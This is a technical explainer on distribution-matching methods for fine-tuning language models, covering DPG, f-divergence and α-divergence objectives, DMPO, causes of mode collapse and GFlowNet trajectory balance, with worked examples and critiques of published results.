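Khalifa and colleagues had no validation data, so they compared KL divergences instead. They also tested the rule against a fixed proposal, using three words of different rarity. Updating the proposal made training converge much faster, and the advantage was larger for rarer words. One of their harder constraints, the word "amusing", illustrates why. It appears in about 6 of every 100,000 samples from the reference model, so a round of 20,480 samples contains it 1.2 times on average, and 29 percent of rounds don't contain it at all. Once the policy has learned to use the word more often, a proposal copied from it supplies many more useful samples.

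### Weights in the four-answer example

The table shows the weights divided by Z, which makes them average 1 over the proposal's samples. The filtered target is 93.75 percent A and 6.25 percent B, and the balanced target is half A and half B. The last two columns are for a case where the policy has drifted toward A, perhaps after a few unlucky batches, and has become the proposal.

| Answer | Reference model as proposal | Weight, filtered target | Weight, balanced target | Drifted proposal | Weight, filtered target |
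|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.1 | 1.7 | 90% | 1.04 |
| B | 2% | 3.1 | 25 | 1% | 6.25 |
| C | 8% | 0 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 0 | 0 | 6% | 0 |

At the start, with the filtered target, A and B get the same weight although B is much rarer. B gets a large weight only when the proposal produces it less often than the target does, either because the target raises its probability or because the policy has started to produce it less often. In the drifted case, each sample of B counts six times as much as a sample of A, which pulls the policy back toward the target.

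The drifted policy would also pass the test in step 5. Its forward KL from the target is 0.15, compared with 1.14 for the reference model, even though the probability of B has fallen from 2 percent to 1. Most of the improvement comes from the policy no longer answering D.

Large weights make training noisy. With the balanced target and batches of 100 samples, B should contribute half of the total weight. But 13 percent of batches contain no B, and 14 percent contain it at least four times, which gives it at least twice its intended weight. Khalifa and colleagues used larger batches of 2,048 samples. Recent methods also clip large weights, which introduces some bias.

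### A policy gradient with nothing to maximize

When the proposal is the current policy, the DPG update has the same form as the policy gradient, with P/π_θ in place of the reward. With a binary target, the two updates are identical on the first step, because the policy still equals π_ref and P/π_ref is b. They differ once the policy moves away from π_ref.

Korbak and colleagues explain why DPG is not a form of reward maximization. The quantity P/π_θ depends on the policy, so maximizing its average would require a second term in the gradient, which DPG leaves out. Including that term would be pointless because the average of P/π_θ over the policy's own samples is the sum of P, which is Z for every policy that covers the target.

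This resemblance still lets DPG use a baseline, as policy gradient methods do. The usual baseline, the average reward, equals Z here. Subtracting it gives each response an advantage of P/π_θ − Z, or p/π_θ − 1 after division by Z. If the samples come from a separate proposal q, the baseline becomes Z·π_θ/q.

For the drifted policy, the DPG advantages after division by Z are +0.04 for A, +5.25 for B, and −1 for C and D. Ordinary reward maximization would give +0.09 for A and B and −0.91 for C and D. In the idealized policy from the first section, it would therefore raise A's logit 90 times as fast as B's. Under DPG, each logit changes at a rate of p − π_θ, so B's rises slightly faster than A's, and all logits stop changing when the policy reaches the target.

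The baseline reduces noise in two ways. First, it lets the policy learn directly from rejected responses, which would otherwise have a weight of zero, by lowering their probability. Second, it keeps each sample's update close to zero when the policy is near the target. Without the baseline, every accepted response there would have a weight of about 1, so each sample's update would still raise its own probability, and these updates would cancel only on average.

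### What the early experiments found

The original tests used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and texts of 25 or 40 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues set 17 binary constraints. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list on some topic, and four required a classifier to assign a certain label, such as "very positive". They compared GDC with plain policy gradients on b and on the score P, and with KL-penalized PPO.

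The plain policy gradient on b soon met the constraints almost every time, but its text degenerated into strings like "high quality performance high quality performance product". Using P as the reward kept the text fluent but eliminated its variety, because the best policy for that reward always produces the most probable accepted text. In one test with the "very positive" constraint, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. The penalized PPO model produced that sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 and another sentence 3,560 times. The GDC examples from the same test each appeared once. Averaged over the 17 tasks, GDC stayed closest to the reference model and had the most varied output, while penalized PPO met the constraints slightly more often.

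Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 on ten tasks, six of them binary, and added the baseline. The table shows results for two of the binary tasks. The last column shows how much the wording of different samples overlaps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Constraint | Method | Meets it | KL from reference | Forward KL from target | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | Reference model | 0% | 0 | 6.02 | 0.82 |
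| | Policy gradient | 100% | 78.39 | 134.31 | 0.96 |
| | Penalized PPO | 82% | 5.88 | 4.56 | 0.88 |
| | DPG | 65% | 5.06 | 2.57 | 0.87 |
| | DPG with baseline | 69% | 4.74 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Positive sentiment | Reference model | 17% | 0.01 | 2.06 | 0.81 |
| | Policy gradient | 100% | 80.07 | 153.75 | 0.95 |
| | Penalized PPO | 98% | 5.98 | 5.70 | 0.91 |
| | DPG | 59% | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.87 |
| | DPG with baseline | 60% | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.87 |

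These results are strong evidence against unpenalized reward maximization, but much weaker evidence against the penalized kind. In both papers, the PPO runs adjusted the penalty during training to aim for a KL of 6 from the reference model, whatever the task. The positive-sentiment target needs a KL of only about 2, so PPO could move three times as far from the reference model as necessary. In the 2020 experiments, GDC also used batches eight times as large as the competing methods did.

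DPG fell well short too. The positive-sentiment target always meets the constraint and has a KL of about 2 from the original model. The trained policy had moved almost that far but met the constraint only 60 percent of the time. To investigate this gap, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned on most of them in the ordinary way. The model with the best validation loss used the word in only 56 percent of its texts, and further training led to overfitting. They suggest that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. With so few training texts, though, the overfitting may be due more to the size of the dataset than to the model. Forward KL also penalizes this kind of failure only lightly. A policy that matches the target perfectly in 56 percent of its samples and violates the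 constraint in the rest has a forward KL of just 0.58.

Adding the baseline brought modest gains at the standard batch size. It improved constraint satisfaction on seven of the ten tasks and lowered the KL from the reference model on all ten. The paper also claims a lower forward KL on all ten, but its results show a rise from 0.24 to 0.87 on one task, generating sports biographies with half of them about women. The gains were larger with small batches. With 256 samples per batch, DPG with the baseline included "amazing" in half of its texts after a million samples, while DPG without it never reached half.

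The forward KL figures may be unreliable because they are estimated by importance sampling of events that may be very rare. For the word "WikiLeaks", the paper reports a forward KL of 0.00 for a PPO policy that used the word only 68 percent of the time. The true value is at least log(1/0.68), or 0.39.

### Constraints on a whole distribution

For the biography tests, Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. In one run, they set a target for half the generated biographies to be about women, judged by their pronouns. In another, they set target shares for four groups of professions at once.

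| Feature | Wanted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7% | 36% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Art | 40% | 10% | 32% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 12% |

All the shares moved in the right direction or stayed where they should, but the paper describes them as close to the desired values, which is generous for women and science. Part of the shortfall may come from the target. The search for λ stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single feature allows a miss of up to 10 percentage points, so the target for women could have been as low as 40 percent. This can't explain the result for science, which missed by 20 points.

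Four further runs required every biography to be about someone in one profession and half of them to be about women. Across these runs, 75 to 93 percent of the biographies matched the required profession, and 29 to 38 percent were about women.

Newer work also matches averages over many outputs. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model so that the statistics of learned features in its completions match those in good examples. Their method uses no verifier, but on coding and translation it was as accurate as reinforcement learning with one.

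### Adding prompts

With prompts, each x has its own target and its own Z(x), so the learning rate can no longer absorb Z. If the reference model gives acceptable responses to one prompt half the time and to another 1 percent of the time, leaving Z out makes the first prompt count 50 times as much at the start of training. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) solves this by drawing several responses to each prompt, averaging their weights to estimate Z(x), and dividing each weight by that estimate. A prompt with no acceptable response among its samples still contributes nothing to the update.

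One test of this method trained a small English-to-French translation model to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2" in the French text. The share of translations that did so rose from 0.6 percent to about 70 percent, with almost no loss of translation quality. With a plain policy gradient, the model learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation, while penalized PPO barely changed the model. In a second test, a 125-million-parameter model wrote Python functions, and the share that compiled rose from about 40 to about 65 percent while the functions kept their usual length and complexity. Training with the policy gradient led the model to write shorter functions, which have less room for errors, and training with PPO led it to write simple, repetitive ones.

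Replacing Z(x) with a single constant gave clearly worse results on a summarization task but nearly equal results on code. Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference to how much Z(x) varies within each task. The chance of an acceptable response differed more between news articles than between Python functions.

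## What changes when a different divergence from the target is minimized?

A distributional policy gradient lowers the forward KL from the target, and KL-regularized reward maximization lowers the reverse KL. Both are f-divergences, and a trainer can minimize any divergence in this family with nearly the same code. The divergences considered here have the same optimum if the model can represent the target exactly, but they differ in which mistakes training corrects first and how noisy the updates are.

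### One gradient for every divergence

An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the target:

D_f(π_θ || p) = E[f(π_θ(y)/p(y))], with y drawn from p

Responses with zero probability under the target don't contribute to this average, so the definition adds a term equal to the policy's total probability on those responses times f′(∞), the slope that f approaches at very large ratios.

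Go and colleagues prove that the gradient has the same form as a policy gradient:

∇D_f(π_θ || p) = E[f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) · ∇ log π_θ(y)], with y drawn from π_θ

Each response contributes p·f(π_θ/p) to the divergence. Its derivative with respect to π_θ is f′(π_θ/p), because the factor p cancels. Since ∇π_θ equals π_θ·∇ log π_θ, the gradient's sum over all responses becomes an average of f′(π_θ/p)·∇ log π_θ over the policy's own samples. This works as long as the policy gives some probability to every response in the target, which a language model does.

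Training moves against this gradient, so each sampled response gets a pseudo-reward of −f′(π_θ/p). The paper's printed algorithm omits the minus sign and would push the policy away from the target. Go and colleagues call the method f-DPG. In the table, w is the importance weight p/π_θ, which is above 1 when the policy produces a response too rarely.

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | Pseudo-reward if p = 0 |
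|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log w − 1 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½·abs(1 − t) | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | −½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log((1 + w)/2) | −0.69 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's probabilities and the target's. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of the policy and the target from their average.

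The drifted policy from the previous section gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 90, 1, 3 and 6 percent. The anchored target at β = 0.1 gives them 90.7, 6.0, 3.3 and 0.01 percent. The policy therefore produces B, a good answer, too rarely and D, a bad one, too often. The next table shows each answer's pseudo-reward minus the average.

| Divergence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +0.01 | +5.04 | +0.09 | −1.00 |
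| Reverse KL | +0.38 | +2.17 | +0.46 | −6.22 |
| Total variation | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +0.03 | +1.28 | +0.07 | −0.67 |

The learning rate can offset differences in scale between rows, so the useful comparison is within a row. Under forward KL, the reward for B is five times as large as the penalty for D. Under reverse KL, the penalty for D is nearly three times as large as the reward for B. Under Jensen–Shannon, the reward for B is about twice the penalty for D. Total variation penalizes D but rewards B no more than A, because the reward depends only on whether an answer is too rare, not on how far it falls short.

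In the idealized policy with one logit per answer, where common answers get more updates, forward KL raises B's logit about seven times as fast as A's. Under the other three divergences, A's logit rises faster than B's, about sixteen times as fast under reverse KL. Minimizing reverse KL would therefore first increase A's probability relative to B's even further while removing D, and would restore B only later.

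### Results on small models

Go and colleagues compared the four objectives on thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small and texts of 40 tokens. They tuned the training settings on the forward KL version, which gave that version an advantage.

One group of tasks required a particular word, such as "amusing" or "WikiLeaks". The targets were either the filtered reference model or the anchored target with a reward of 1 for using the word. Reverse KL could be used only with the anchored targets, because its distance from a filtered target is infinite. In another task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability φ that the text had positive sentiment. β was 0.1, so the target was proportional to π_ref·φ^10. The table gives averages for both kinds of task. As before, overlap measures how much wording different samples share.

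| Divergence minimized | Contains the word | Overlap, word tasks | Overlap, sentiment | Entropy, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 159 |
| Total variation | 60% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 158 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 158 |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 151 |

The standard deviations for the first column run from 9 to 20 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. More surprisingly, forward KL came last on the word tasks even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL. Since all the objectives share a target, an objective that makes steadier progress can get closer to it by every measure.

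Go and colleagues suspect that forward KL made slower progress because its pseudo-rewards vary so much. With a filtered target, all usable divergences have the same gradient direction at first, because the pseudo-reward takes only two values, one for accepted texts and one for rejected texts. The differences appear later, when accepted texts have very different weights. Under forward KL, a text with a weight of 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as one with a weight of 1, so a single sample can dominate a batch. Under Jensen–Shannon, the pseudo-rewards for these two texts are 6.2 and 0, and under total variation, no pseudo-reward exceeds one half.

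Batches of 2,048 reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged. Go and colleagues drew samples from the current policy, without the separate proposal distribution that had stabilized earlier versions of DPG. Their results show that forward KL is hard to minimize with this estimator, but a better sampling scheme might narrow the gap.

On the sentiment task, minimizing reverse KL is ordinary KL-regularized reward maximization. It gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment scores, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and its samples were the least varied. The other objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. Forward KL had the opposite weakness, in that it could produce text that the target makes very unlikely. One of its six published samples was a line of baseball statistics that the classifier gave a 0.06 chance of being positive.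 If the reference model gave the same probability to this text and to one rated 1, the target would make this text less than a trillionth as likely as the other.

The best divergence was different on other tasks. Reverse KL did best when the target was biographies that were all about science and half about women, though it lost some variety. Total variation did badly on the task of making texts about Muslims as respectful as texts about Christians. The model started close to that target, and near the target total variation's pseudo-reward keeps jumping between a half and minus a half. On factual summaries and working Python code, Jensen–Shannon got closer to the target than forward KL did.

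Go and colleagues also tried models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on the sentiment task. Scores rose with size, but the ranking of the objectives barely changed. The researchers recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default because no other objective beat it on both alignment and diversity in any experiment. That is reasonable advice for short texts, but the experiments didn't test outputs thousands of tokens long, such as those of reasoning models, where weights can be far more extreme.

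### From forward KL to plain policy gradient

A single parameter α can move training gradually from one KL direction to the other. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a subfamily of the f-divergences, in a method called α-DPG. The pseudo-reward is

(w^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

At α = 0, this reward is w − 1, the forward KL reward with its baseline. As α approaches 1, it approaches log w, the reverse KL reward up to a constant. The version used in practice drops the division by 1 − α and caps the rest at 10. Its target is the filtered one, so every wrong answer gets a reward of −1.

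When α is just below 1, the method is almost the same as REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient on the verifier's score. Raising any positive number to a power close to zero gives about 1, while zero stays zero, so every correct answer earns nearly the same reward, however rare it has become.

Kruszewski and colleagues also prove a formula that separates the two kinds of mistake. Let q be the policy's accuracy, and let π_c be the policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1. Then, for α between 0 and 1,

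D_α(π_θ, p) = (1 − q^α) / (α(1 − α)) + q^α·D_α(π_c, p)

The first term is the penalty for wrong answers, and the second is the penalty for splitting probability among the correct answers differently from the target. The table applies the formula to the drifted policy, which is right 91 percent of the time. Its target is now the filtered one, with 93.75 percent A and 6.25 percent B. The last column compares w^(1−α) for the two correct answers.

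| α | Cost of wrong answers | Cost of imbalance between A and B | Credit for B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.094 | 0.058 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.904 | 0.033 | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 90.0 | 0.031 | 1.002 |

The imbalance accounts for more than a third of the divergence at α = 0, but at α = 0.999, wrong answers contribute almost three thousand times as much as the imbalance. The optimum is still the filtered target, but the divergence barely penalizes the wrong balance between A and B.

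The cap changes training at low values of α. At α = 0, it takes effect when w reaches 11, so a correct answer that is a hundred times too rare gets no more credit than one that is eleven times too rare. Capped training at α = 0 therefore only approximately minimizes forward KL. In theorem-proving experiments, low values of α generally favored coverage and high values favored precision.

### Is DMPO a forward KL method?

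*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which is meant to get the covering behavior of forward KL without sampling from the target. To avoid that sampling, DMPO compares two distributions over the small group of responses that GRPO already samples.

For a group of G responses, the target share of response i is

p_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

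The policy's share uses φ_i, the average log-probability per token of response i:

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j)

Li and colleagues add the mean squared difference, (1/G)·Σ(p_i − q_i)², to the usual GRPO loss with a weight λ. The target contains no reference model, although the GRPO loss may include a KL penalty.

The squared error has been presented as a stable approximation to forward KL, based on a second-order expansion around p = q. But that expansion gives ½·Σ(p_i − q_i)²/p_i for both forward and reverse KL, so it cannot show that the loss behaves like forward KL rather than reverse KL. The expansion also divides each term by p_i, which gives more weight to errors on low-probability responses, and the squared error omits this weighting.

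Forward KL would have been stable here, and it would have pulled harder on responses with a small share. The reason given for not using it directly is that its gradient contains p_i/q_i, which can grow without limit. But that ratio multiplies the gradient of q_i, which contains a factor of q_i that cancels the denominator. The gradient of the group-level forward KL is therefore Σ(q_i − p_i)·∇φ_i, with every coefficient between −1 and 1.

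Averaging log-probabilities over tokens is a bigger departure. If two correct responses each have 400 tokens and one is a million times as likely as the other, their log-probabilities differ by 13.8, or 0.035 per token. Their shares q then differ by only 3.5 percent, so the imbalance barely affects the loss.

This also undermines the paper's formal claim that a policy with zero matching loss samples each response in proportion to exp(r/β). Zero loss makes the difference between two responses' average log-probabilities per token equal to their difference in r/β. If both responses have 400 tokens, their total log-probabilities differ by 400 times that amount. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.1, proportional sampling would make the better response 1.1 times as likely as the other, but zero loss makes it about 10^17 times as likely.

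Finally, the loss covers only responses that appear in the group. If the policy has almost stopped producing a solution, most groups won't contain it, and the loss can't restore it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing the covering behavior as local.

DMPO is therefore better seen as an extra term that pushes per-token likelihoods toward agreement with rewards. It may still help. In the paper's tests on optimization puzzles, DMPO found better solutions than GRPO, and squared error did better than a group-level Jensen–Shannon loss. The comparison didn't include a group-level forward KL, so it is unclear whether covering behavior caused the gain. The policy trained with DMPO also had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO, which is unexpected for a method that spreads probability more widely.

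### Three explanations for mode collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the target distribution. They fit two kinds of policy to a target with two peaks. The first, a single bell curve, cannot fit both peaks well, so it covers one under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL. The second, which has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, recovers both peaks under either divergence. They argue that language models are closer to the second policy, so reverse KL alone shouldn't cause collapse, and a perfectly trained model is narrow only if its target is.

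Kruszewski and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. The filtered target keeps all the variety that the reference model has among correct answers, so they attribute the loss of variety to the divergence, which training minimizes within a limited family of policies. Their best evidence is that varying α while holding the target fixed produced models with different coverage. The shape of the target can't explain that difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether the policy was unable to represent the target or hadn't reached it yet.

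The DMPO paper also blames reverse KL for collapse, but its argument is about the target. Li and colleagues note that GRPO has no entropy bonus, and they treat this as a temperature of zero, where the target puts all its probability on the single best response. A policy that minimized forward KL from that target would collapse too. Their own method uses a temperature of about 1, so it changes both the target and the loss. Also, when several responses tie for the highest reward, the zero-temperature limit of their target divides probability equally among them instead of putting it all on one.

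Go and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews, then trained it to match the original GPT-2. The policy could certainly represent this target because the two models have the same architecture. Under reverse KL, entropy fell sharply at first, but the policy recovered and converged to the target. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim about where training ends, but shows that entropy can still collapse during training. Go and colleagues attribute the recovery to the policy's ability to represent the target. However, this run also had eight times as many training rounds as the sentiment run, where diversity stayed low, although each round used about an eighth as many samples. Stopping early may explain some of the low diversity in the sentiment run.

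A third explanation can apply even when the target is broad and the policy is flexible. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates a policy that chooses among 300 responses, each with its own logit. Two groups of 20 responses are correct and represent two ways of solving a problem. At the start, each group has about 48 percent of the probability, and the wrong responses share the remaining 4 percent. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the two groups remain equally probable.

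They trained this policy with a GRPO-style update on 8, 16 or 32 samples at a time, with 50 runs for each size. The two groups' probabilities diverged, generally more with fewer samples, but stayed equal with an unlimited number of samples. Chance alone caused the gap, because a group that happened to appear more often in one batch was reinforced more and became more likely to appear in the next.

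A second experiment also varied the size of one correct group and the strength of the KL penalty, for 900 runs in total. A group counted as under-sampled once the policy would produce it less than once per batch on average. This happened within 1,000 updates in 832 runs, and the group rose back above the threshold within the next 200 updates in only 2.6 percent of those. In the typical run, its probability fell almost to zero.

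The 832 figure partly reflects where the runs started. The smaller group has only five responses, and with eight samples per batch it starts at 1.5 expected samples per batch, just above the threshold. The low recovery rate is stronger evidence, although 200 updates is a short period. A language model also differs from this toy example because its responses share tokens and weights, so reinforcing one solution can make related solutions more or less likely.

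The simulation shows that a balanced target and a flexible policy are not enough to prevent collapse. It doesn't rule out reverse KL as a contributing cause, because the objective determines how strongly training corrects chance imbalances. Suppose a correct answer has fallen to a tenth of its target share, while other correct answers are near theirs. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, its penalized reward is only 0.01 × log 10, or 0.023, higher than theirs, while the gap between correct and wrong answers is about 1. Under forward KL, its pseudo-reward would be ten times theirs. Forward KL therefore keeps pushing up a rare answer's probability with the same average strength as the answer gets rarer, but it does so through occasional large updates, which are the noise that Go and colleagues observed.

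### Experiments that could separate them

Kruszewski and colleagues propose, as future work, raising α gradually during training so that the policy first learns to cover the correct answers and then to avoid wrong ones. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path of training affects the outcome. If both models have the same coverage, the best fit available to the policy at high α probably determines the outcome.

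Whether the model keeps or loses its variety, the result would be hard to interpret without further controls. The model might keep its variety only because the high-α phase was too short to remove it. It might also lose variety through chance imbalances in sampling, which high α barely resists, even if the policy could represent the target perfectly. Varying the number of samples per prompt would help to identify why variety was lost. A loss of variety that shrinks with more samples points to sampling noise, while one that persists with very many samples and long training points to the policy's limits.

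With a verifier, a researcher can check the target itself without training another model. Generating many responses from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones gives samples from the filtered target. If these are as repetitive as the trained model's answers, the target is narrow and changing the divergence won't help much. If they are clearly more varied, training has lost variety that the target contained.

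The researcher could then fine-tune a model on a large set of these filtered responses and continue training it under reverse KL toward the same target. This model would start close to the target, so the rapid removal of wrong answers early in training could not explain any loss of variety. Repeating the run with small and large groups would distinguish between the two remaining explanations.

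## How does GFlowNet fine-tuning work?

GFlowNet fine-tuning compares the policy's probability for each sampled response with the response's probability under a target distribution, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. The target can be the same anchored distribution as in KL-regularized reward maximization. When training uses only the policy's own samples, the two methods have the same average gradient. GFlowNets add a loss that can also train the policy on stored responses without importance weights, which could bring back good answers that the policy has almost stopped producing.

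### Flow through a network

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, with drug design as the main application. Chemists who test molecules in large batches want many different candidates, because the reward used to rank them is only a rough prediction of the laboratory result. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by adding one fragment to a molecule at a time. It is trained to produce each object x with probability proportional to a positive reward R(x).

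The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through pipes. Water enters at the empty object, flows through one pipe for each possible step, and leaves at the finished objects. The amount that leaves at a finished object x is its reward, R(x). At every point in between, inflow equals outflow, so the total entering is the sum of all rewards, Z. A policy that chooses each step in proportion to the flow through its pipe follows the path of a random drop of water, so it ends at x with probability R(x)/Z.

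In the four-answer example, with the anchored target at β = 1, the total flow is Z = 1.648. Suppose A and B share a first token that C and D don't. A and B have a combined flow of 0.870, so the policy should choose their shared token 0.870 / 1.648 = 52.8 percent of the time. After that token, it should continue to A 93.75 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 49.5 percent, which is A's probability under the target.

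Molecules are harder to sample in proportion to reward because many building orders lead to the same molecule. Bengio and colleagues prove that if a method ignores this, it samples each molecule x in proportion to n(x)·R(x), where n(x) is the number of orders. A molecule with 120 building orders would appear 20 times as often as one with six orders and the same reward. GFlowNets correct this by dividing the flow among the orders. Text written from left to right doesn't need the correction, because each string can be built in only one order. The correction also doesn't help with paraphrases, which count as different strings.

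In the original molecule experiment, the 1,000 best molecules from the GFlowNet had an average structural similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for a method that searches by making small random changes. This is good evidence of variety in a problem with many paths, but it provides little evidence about text, where the GFlowNet's main theoretical advantage over earlier methods disappears.

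### The trajectory balance loss

The original loss compared inflow and outflow at each step, so information about the final reward spread slowly back to the early steps. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced it with a single condition on the whole path. For text, the condition is

Z·π_θ(y) = R(y)

With the anchored target, R(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(η·r(y)), where η = 1/β. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives the residual

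δ(y) = log Z_φ + log [π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] − η·r(y)

The trajectory balance loss is δ(y)². Calculating the true Z would take too much computation, so the trainer adjusts an estimate, Z_φ, along with the policy. When the model is fine-tuned on many prompts, Z_φ depends on the prompt.

The loss is zero for every response only when the policy matches the target:

1. If δ(y) = 0 for every y, then π_θ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(η·r(y))/Z_φ.
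2. The policy's probabilities sum to 1, so Z_φ must equal the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(η·r(y)), which is Z.
3. The policy is therefore the target p. Conversely, if π_θ = p and Z_φ = Z, every residual is zero.

The argument holds only if R is positive everywhere. The filtered target sets R = 0 for wrong answers, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so anyone training with a 0-or-1 verifier has to use a finite η or add a small constant to R.

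Noise in the reward also affects the target. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a GFlowNet trained on a noisy reward samples in proportion to exp(E[log R]). If an object's R is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the GFlowNet samples it as if R were 0.3 instead of the average, 0.5. The anchored target avoids this distortion because log R is linear in r, so noise in r averages out.

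When Z_φ is exact, the residual equals log[π_θ(y)/p(y)]. The table shows this residual for the drifted policy from the earlier sections, with the anchored target at β = 0.1.

| Answer | Policy | Target | Residual δ | Loss δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90.7% | −0.007 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1% | 6.0% | −1.80 | 3.2 |
| C | 3% | 3.3% | −0.09 | 0.008 |
| D | 6% | 0.01% | +6.59 | 43.4 |

A negative residual means that the policy produces the answer too rarely, and a positive one means that it produces the answer too often.

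### Why the gradient is the same on the policy's own samples

Let μ be the distribution that supplies the training samples. The trainer treats the samples as fixed data and ignores the policy's influence on which responses appear. Under that convention, the gradient of δ² is

2·E[δ(y)·∇ log π_θ(y)], with y drawn from μ

In on-policy training, μ is the current policy, and the gradient simplifies in three steps:

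1. Write the residual as δ(y) = log[π_θ(y)/p(y)] + log Z_φ − log Z.
2. The last two terms are the same for every response. They multiply the average of ∇ log π_θ over the policy's own samples, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Both terms drop out.
3. What remains is 2·E[log(π_θ/p)·∇ log π_θ], which is twice the gradient of the reverse KL, KL(π_θ || p).

Trajectory balance therefore has the same average on-policy gradient as KL-regularized reward maximization, up to a constant factor, whatever the value of Z_φ. Whitammer and colleagues prove a general version that also covers objects with many paths. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) adds that the two objectives differ on-policy only in how they reduce gradient variance, provided the rule for dividing flow among paths is fixed. Text meets this condition automatically because each sequence has only one path, as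 *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) points out.

In on-policy training, Z_φ acts as a baseline. For a given policy, the loss is lowest when log Z_φ equals the average of η·r − log(π_θ/π_ref), which is J/β, the penalized objective divided by the temperature. This average is 8.53 for the drifted policy, while the true log Z is 8.89. The gap of 0.37 is the reverse KL from the target, so even a well-fitted Z_φ underestimates Z until the policy reaches the target.

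On-policy trajectory balance has neither a better target than penalized maximization nor a divergence less prone to mode collapse, so it can't avoid mode collapse through either one. Any difference in the average outcome has to come from the samples, the temperature or changes to the loss.

### Learning from stored responses

When the model matches the target distribution, the residual is zero for every response, regardless of where the response came from. The model can therefore be trained off-policy, by minimizing the loss on human demonstrations or on samples from an older policy or a tempered one, which samples at a higher or lower temperature. Bengio and colleagues proved that this leads to the target distribution if the samples cover every response the target can produce and the model can represent the solution.

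Reverse KL lacks this property because it is an average over samples from the current policy. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that estimating its gradient from other samples requires the importance weight π_θ(y)/μ(y), which usually makes the estimate very noisy. For example, if the current policy makes each token of a stored 500-token response 2 percent more likely than the old policy did, the weight is about 20,000.

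The next table shows how the loss changes each answer's logit in the idealized policy with one logit per answer. The calculation starts from the drifted policy and uses the exact Z. The loss is half the squared residual, to avoid a factor of 2.

| Source of samples | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.37 |
| A store holding A and B equally often | −0.81 | +0.89 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
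| Half from each | −0.24 | +0.46 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

Training on the policy's own samples mainly lowers the probability of D and hardly raises that of B. Training on stored samples quickly restores B's probability but hardly affects D's, because D isn't in the store. Training on a mixture lowers D's probability and restores B's. The optimum is the same whenever the samples cover every answer.

Off-policy training still requires someone or something to find B first. It is also sensitive to errors in Z_φ. If log Z_φ is too high by 1, the stored samples raise B's logit by 0.40 instead of 0.89, whereas the same error has no effect on average in on-policy training. Errors in Z_φ are one cause of unstable training.

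If the model can't match the target exactly, the choice of training samples determines which mistakes it makes. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences from the target is at most a constant times the square root of the average loss, multiplied by a factor that grows when the samples cover part of the space poorly. A low loss on a broad set of samples therefore guarantees that both divergences are small, but this guarantee is much weaker if the set is narrow.

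### Balancing parts of a response

Trajectory balance gives one residual for a whole response, so its signal can be noisy when responses are long. Subtrajectory balance applies the same idea to parts of a response. Let F(s) be the total R of all responses that begin with the prefix s. For a prefix s and a longer prefix s′ that extends it, balance requires

F(s)·π_θ(s′ | s) = F(s′)

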